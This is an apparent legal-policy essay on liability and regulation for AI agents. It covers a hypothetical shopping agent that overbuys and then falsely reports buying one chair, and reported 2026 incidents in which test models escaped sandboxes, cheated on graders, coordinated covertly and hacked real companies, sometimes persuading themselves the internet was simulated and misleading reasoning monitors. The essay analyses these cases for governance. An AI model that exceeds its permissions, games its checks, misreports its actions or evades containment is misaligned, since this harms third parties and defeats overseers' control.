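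California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. They can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to somebody else's fault. AB 316 wouldn't remove Perplexity's main defence, because Perplexity says that the customer acted, while Amazon stressed the Assistant's autonomy.

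Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a more general answer in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law depends on what someone intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin think AI programs have no intentions, so a company might escape liability if a court looked for intention in its software. They would treat AI programs as risky agents and judge the people and companies who design and use them by objective standards. A court could ask whether a company took reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable results of its choices. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human worker with software.

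Ayres and Balkin agree with Perplexity that the software has no intentions, but they don't conclude that only the user is responsible. Their proposal fits negligence law easily but fits crimes like hacking less well, because presuming an intention could convict someone who never had it. It also leaves courts to decide what reasonable care means for a technology with few settled practices.

### Ten chairs

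Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy one office chair for at most $300. The agent finds one at $280 but enters the quantity as ten, clicks through the shop's confirmation page and pays $2,800. It then tells her that it has bought one chair, so she sees no reason to use the shop's one-hour window for free cancellation. When ten chairs arrive, she returns nine. For each, she pays a 20 per cent restocking fee ($56) and $25 for shipping, so the mistake costs her $729.

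The agent's provider had seen similar errors in testing but added no check before payment. It had built the agent on another company's general-purpose model.

Under the electronic-agent rules, the customer is probably bound by the order, because the agent was her tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel a mistaken order only if she made the error while using the other side's software and it gave her no chance to correct it. Here her own software made the error, and the shop provided a confirmation page. Ordinary contract law might release her if the shop had reason to know of the mistake, as it would if someone ordered 10,000 chairs to a flat, but an order for ten might not look suspicious. She could try to recover the $729 from the provider under their contract, though software contracts often exclude such losses.

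*Moffatt* supports her claim because the agent's message was false. The provider is responsible for what its product tells her, and she would have cancelled for free if it had told her the truth. By that reasoning, the provider owes her the full $729. If the agent had sent no message, *Moffatt* wouldn't apply.

With a human shopper, she would be bound only if she had given the shop reason to believe that the shopper was allowed to order ten chairs. Handing over her login and saved card might be enough. If she was bound, she could recover her loss from the shopper, and if she wasn't, the shop could recover its own, so the shopper should end up paying either way.

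Under AB 316, if she sued for negligence in California, neither the provider nor the model's developer could argue that the AI had acted on its own. But the law doesn't assign the loss to anyone, and she might still lose, because American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, especially where a contract already governs the relationship. Claims over defective products mostly have the same limit.

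Ayres and Balkin's approach requires a judgement about which precautions are reasonable. Suppose one order in 10,000 goes wrong like this, so the average loss is about 7 cents an order. Asking every customer to confirm takes five seconds, which costs about 3 cents if their time is worth $20 an hour. The check is worth having at that error rate but not at one in 100,000, when the average loss is under a cent. Asking only when the quantity or price differs from the instruction would cost almost nothing at either rate, so a reasonable provider would include that check.

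| Rule | Customer | Agent provider | Model developer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic-agent contract rules | Bears the $729 | Pays only if its contract with her allows it | Pays nothing | Bears a loss only if it had reason to know of the mistake |
| *Moffatt* | Recovers the $729 | Pays, because of the false message | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Agency law, with a human shopper | Recovers from the shopper, or isn't bound | The shopper takes this place and pays | No equivalent | Keeps the sale or recovers from the shopper |
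| AB 316 | Must still prove a claim | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | Unaffected |
| Ayres and Balkin | Bears a share if she was careless, for instance by switching off a check | Probably pays most or all | Pays only if it was careless too | Pays nothing on these facts |

The model's developer mostly escapes liability because it never saw the order and someone else decided to let the agent pay without review. The developer could be liable if it had advertised the model for unattended shopping and knew the model often misread quantities.

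It seems right to hold the customer to her contract with the shop, because the shop can't see her instructions to the agent and needs to rely on orders. The provider should then reimburse her if it left out a sensible check, since it knows how often its agent makes mistakes and can fix them for everyone. But few people will sue over $729, and the best evidence of what she asked for and what the agent clicked may be on the provider's servers. A duty to keep those records and give customers a copy would make authorisation much easier to prove.

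## Models that entered outside systems in 2026: every target tried on one kind of incident

Perplexity's agent had a customer's permission to enter Amazon's site. In 2026, however, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computers without anyone's permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Each kind of AI rule could arguably cover these incidents, so they are useful for comparing the rules.

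### What happened and who noticed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking exercises. Each test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the isolation, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and went looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

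The agents were trying to cheat. Of the exercises discussed on the message board, 198 (93 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grading software would accept. They carried on because they had read about a stricter version of the grader, which OpenAI wasn't using, so the break-in gained them nothing.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. The agents hacked a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

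One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what it meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only a week after the event. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

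OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The instructions told the model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
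- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which gave the model a way into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Neither of the first two victims Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* counts only Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Meta has also disclosed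 hacking by its models, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI confirmed a further incident involving a German wiki. Axios reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, a much broader category than break-ins.

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. If a law required only one report soon after discovery, regulators would have received only the first explanation, so the law should probably also require a follow-up report.

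### The Hugging Face break-in under six rules

**Output rules.** The agents' outputs were commands and messages to one another, which the public was never meant to read. China's content rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and hacking isn't among the 31 risks in its standard. A longer list of forbidden content wouldn't help much, because the same command can be legitimate on a practice machine and criminal on somebody else's server. Monitoring the agents' text could have exposed the break-in, since one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but monitoring is a process duty.

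**Capability review.** The federal scheme tests for the right ability, but it applies before release, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. Government testers had already examined GPT-5.6, and it went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. Customers got it with stronger safeguards than OpenAI used in its own tests, so approving the version on sale wouldn't have made the laboratory any safer.

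Capability rules may even add to this risk. Hacking tests are dangerous, and a law that requires more of them will cause more accidents unless it also sets standards for the test environment.

Among the rules for developers, the **EU duties** come closest to addressing this kind of incident. The Code of Practice covers both loss of control and cyberattacks, and it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If an inspector had asked in June how OpenAI isolated its tests, and had heard about the observation in May, the duty to reduce systemic risks might have prevented the break-in. That is optimistic, because the AI Office has a small staff and couldn't yet enforce these duties.

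It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI designed its test for an isolated laboratory, but the test ended up on another company's live servers. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because this was testing before release, while the Commission could argue that it doesn't because the test took place in real world conditions.

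California's emergency services office said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Anthropic's incidents probably do too, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt to hide evidence. A lower threshold would have given the state more information but wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the time limit for reporting runs from discovery and the agents had already disrupted Hugging Face's systems by then. OpenAI's safety framework could have helped if it had included a promise to verify the isolation before every test. California is considering firmer requirements, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November.

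**Product liability.** Nobody had bought the research model, so it is hard to call it a product. The EU's new product liability directive also lets only individuals claim, not companies. A negligence claim is more promising. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect civil suits to depend on whether the laboratory took precautions against foreseeable harm, and foreseeability becomes easier to prove as incidents accumulate. The warning signs in May would help Hugging Face prove it, but the company's losses are mostly financial, and negligence claims for such losses often fail.

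**Computer-access law.** Hugging Face hadn't authorised the entry. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit held that the user of an agent is the one who accesses a website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that this may give developers some protection. The ruling gives OpenAI less protection because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no customer using them.

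One part of the federal hacking law covers reckless damage, but only by someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that switching off safeguards on a capable model with a link to outside networks could be reckless. Even if it were, the unauthorised access would still have to be intentional.

Their precedents have the same gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program did more damage than he intended, but he had meant it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a software update had unintended effects on a car, but Porsche had meant to send it. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay inside. A court could infer intent from the instruction to hack something, but that inference would be strained under a mainly criminal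 statute.

| Rule | Prevent the break-in? | Detect it? | Compensate Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output rule | No | No | No |
| Federal capability review | No, because the main model wasn't for release | No | No |
| EU duties | Possibly, if somebody had inspected the test environment | Only after OpenAI knew | No |
| SB 53 | Only if OpenAI had promised better isolation and kept the promise | No report was due, according to the state | No |
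| Product liability and negligence | Only by deterrence | No | Negligence, perhaps |
| Computer-access law | Only by deterrence | No | Only if a court finds intentional access |

Hugging Face's own security staff detected the break-in, and AI law played no part. Liability might do more in a future incident. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved them before reducing a safeguard, because such a record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. A company that follows this advice adopts a small process rule that no legislature required.

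### Two hundred steps

A chatbot's dangerous answer can usually be judged by reading it, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that would each pass inspection. Suppose an office agent is allowed to read the payroll file, use an outside translation service and email suppliers. When a supplier asks for "the updated list", the agent translates the payroll file and sends it to them, using each tool within its permissions. OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorised communication often began innocently, when one agent left itself a note and another came across it.

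Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it has about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once in 200 steps (1 − 0.999^200). To reduce that to 1 per cent, it would have to get each step right 99.995 per cent of the time. Hugging Face counted about 17,000 actions in under two days, and over that many steps even a 99.995 per cent success rate leaves a 57 per cent chance of at least one failure.

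Such a figure would be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in 20,000, a tester would need about 60,000 steps without a failure, far more than the 1,000 answers that China's standard requires.

Real steps aren't independent, so the 18 per cent isn't a forecast. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, and most failures are harmless. But a mistake can affect everything after it. Mythos 5 concluded early that the real internet was a simulation, and later treated the real machines installing its package as part of the exercise. Counting bad steps would miss this, because most of the steps would have been acceptable in a simulation.

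Capability tests also miss whatever people connect to a model after testing. In Anthropic's incidents, an open internet connection turned an exercise into an attack, although nobody had retrained the model. A customer who gives a shopping agent access to a company bank account makes a similar change, and the developer's safety framework may not cover it because the developer didn't grant the access.

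### Is a model or a system the right thing to regulate?

Gardhouse and colleagues think these problems require more than adjustments to existing rules. They object to what they call artifact-centric governance, meaning rules built around a particular model or system. In their reading, the EU's AI Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that a regulator can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. These assumptions hold tolerably well for software that scores loan applications, but all three are harder to sustain for an agent that chooses its own tools and adapts as it works.

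The main example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine and told it to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for unusual drinks and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. By the end of the month it had lost money. The later version at The Wall Street Journal also lost money, and it ordered live fish for the machine.

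No single output was the failure here, since any shopkeeper might give a discount. The later version did well in Anthropic's offices, so it would have passed a test there. Gardhouse and colleagues argue from cases like this that the Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, are a poor fit for agents. Robustness fits better but is hard to achieve. The Act's requirement for human oversight is also awkward for systems meant to work without a human.

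They also describe a "many hands" problem. One company builds the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each has information the others need. The Act relies on providers to pass information along, which doesn't help much if the harm arises from a combination that none of them saw. The authorities check only intermittently, the EU's AI Office and national bodies split enforcement, and the work needs technical staff that governments struggle to hire. They conclude that regulators need tools to oversee agents in use and intervene when necessary.

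This is persuasive about monitoring, but it goes too far if it means that rules on models are pointless. A rule on systems could require the changes that improved the vending agent, namely a better model and a supervisor. The model also made a clear difference in Anthropic's later tests. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic admits, however, that its checks before release had given no warning.

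Nannini and colleagues start from the same Act and are more hopeful about its categories. The Act does not define "agent", which they regard as deliberate. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that sends emails or issues refunds easily fits this definition. The duties that apply depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. For a coding agent, unlike a recruitment agent, the Act usually imposes only transparency duties, though EU cybersecurity laws may also apply.

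These authors see a provider's basic task as making a complete inventory of what the agent can do, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. They accept that there is little guidance. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents, and most of the technical standards were still drafts.

The two papers agree that the Act covers agents but differ over how much that achieves. Nannini and colleagues are stricter on one point, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. If they are right, the existing categories will rule out some of the agents that worry Gardhouse and colleagues once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

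Neither approach would have handled the summer's incidents well. Hacking tests aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. And an inventory of Anthropic's test environment would have recorded no connection to the internet, because neither Anthropic nor its partner knew there was one. Somebody has to check the inventory by testing the environment for outside connections.

### Permissions and logs

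If the danger depends on what an agent can access, a law could regulate that access directly. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent as few privileges as it needs and enforcing the limits outside the model, so that the model can't gain more privileges through mistaken reasoning. China's 2026 policy opinions on agents already target permissions, though the opinions only guide future rules. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the limits in every prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

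Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it if it finds a way around the limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they obtained administrator rights that nobody had given them. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, and if it asks for approval every few minutes, people will start approving requests without reading them. A law would do better to require approval only for steps that are expensive or hard to reverse.

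There is more law on logs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties along with the rest of the high-risk rules. Anthropic's experience suggests that six months is too short. Its fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, and a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then.

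Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Records of network traffic and commands are better evidence than a model's written reasoning, which can mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation misled them too. The main objection to compulsory logs is privacy, since a personal agent's records might include its owner's medical appointments, bank balance and arguments with a landlord.

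### Names and registers

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that it had an intruder but didn't learn whose it was until days later. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registering and identifying AI agents, much as companies have to register before they do business. A victim could then trace an agent to a person or company that a court has jurisdiction over, and websites or banks could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

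Financial law already does part of this. The EU's MiFID II directive requires trading venues to be able to tell which orders came from an algorithm, which algorithm it was and who was responsible for it. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law creates a general register of agents.

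A stock exchange has a limited number of members and can expel one that leaves off the label, but no equivalent body controls access to the internet. Anyone can run an open-weight model at home without registering it. Honest users would lose some anonymity, while criminals would ignore the rule. It is also unclear what to register. OpenAI's test involved many copies of the same model, which divided up work and took on one another's goals, so they might be registered as one agent or as thousands.

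Registering AI agents would have done little to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI had no reason to register agents that were never supposed to leave a sandbox, and the agents got in with other people's login details. A register is more useful for commercial agents like Perplexity's, because their owners want shops to let the agents in.

### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors make a more ambitious proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when the user tells them to, as a decent employee would. The law would give agents duties without giving them rights. Refusal matters most for agents that work for governments. Officials who want to do something illegal usually need help from many people, some of whom refuse, and replacing those people with obedient software would remove that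 check.

It remains a proposal, and it has difficulties. Laws conflict between countries, and an agent that followed Chinese content law would censor its users. Many laws also depend on judgements that courts take years to make. In the Amazon case, for example, two courts disagreed about whether a shopping agent's visit broke the law. A short list of serious crimes would be easier to apply than all laws, and it would certainly include breaking into a stranger's servers.

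The summer's incidents suggest that knowing the law is only part of the problem. The OpenAI agent that called its attack "arguably unauthorized" then weighed this against getting the answer. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. A duty to obey the law would therefore also need a duty to check the facts, so that an agent treats a system as real and off limits until it has good evidence otherwise.

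This is hard to test for. In Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A model that correctly recognises a simulation would get the same score as a reckless model that uses the claim as an excuse. To tell them apart, a tester would need an environment that the model couldn't distinguish from the real internet, and that nobody could mistake for permission to attack the real internet.
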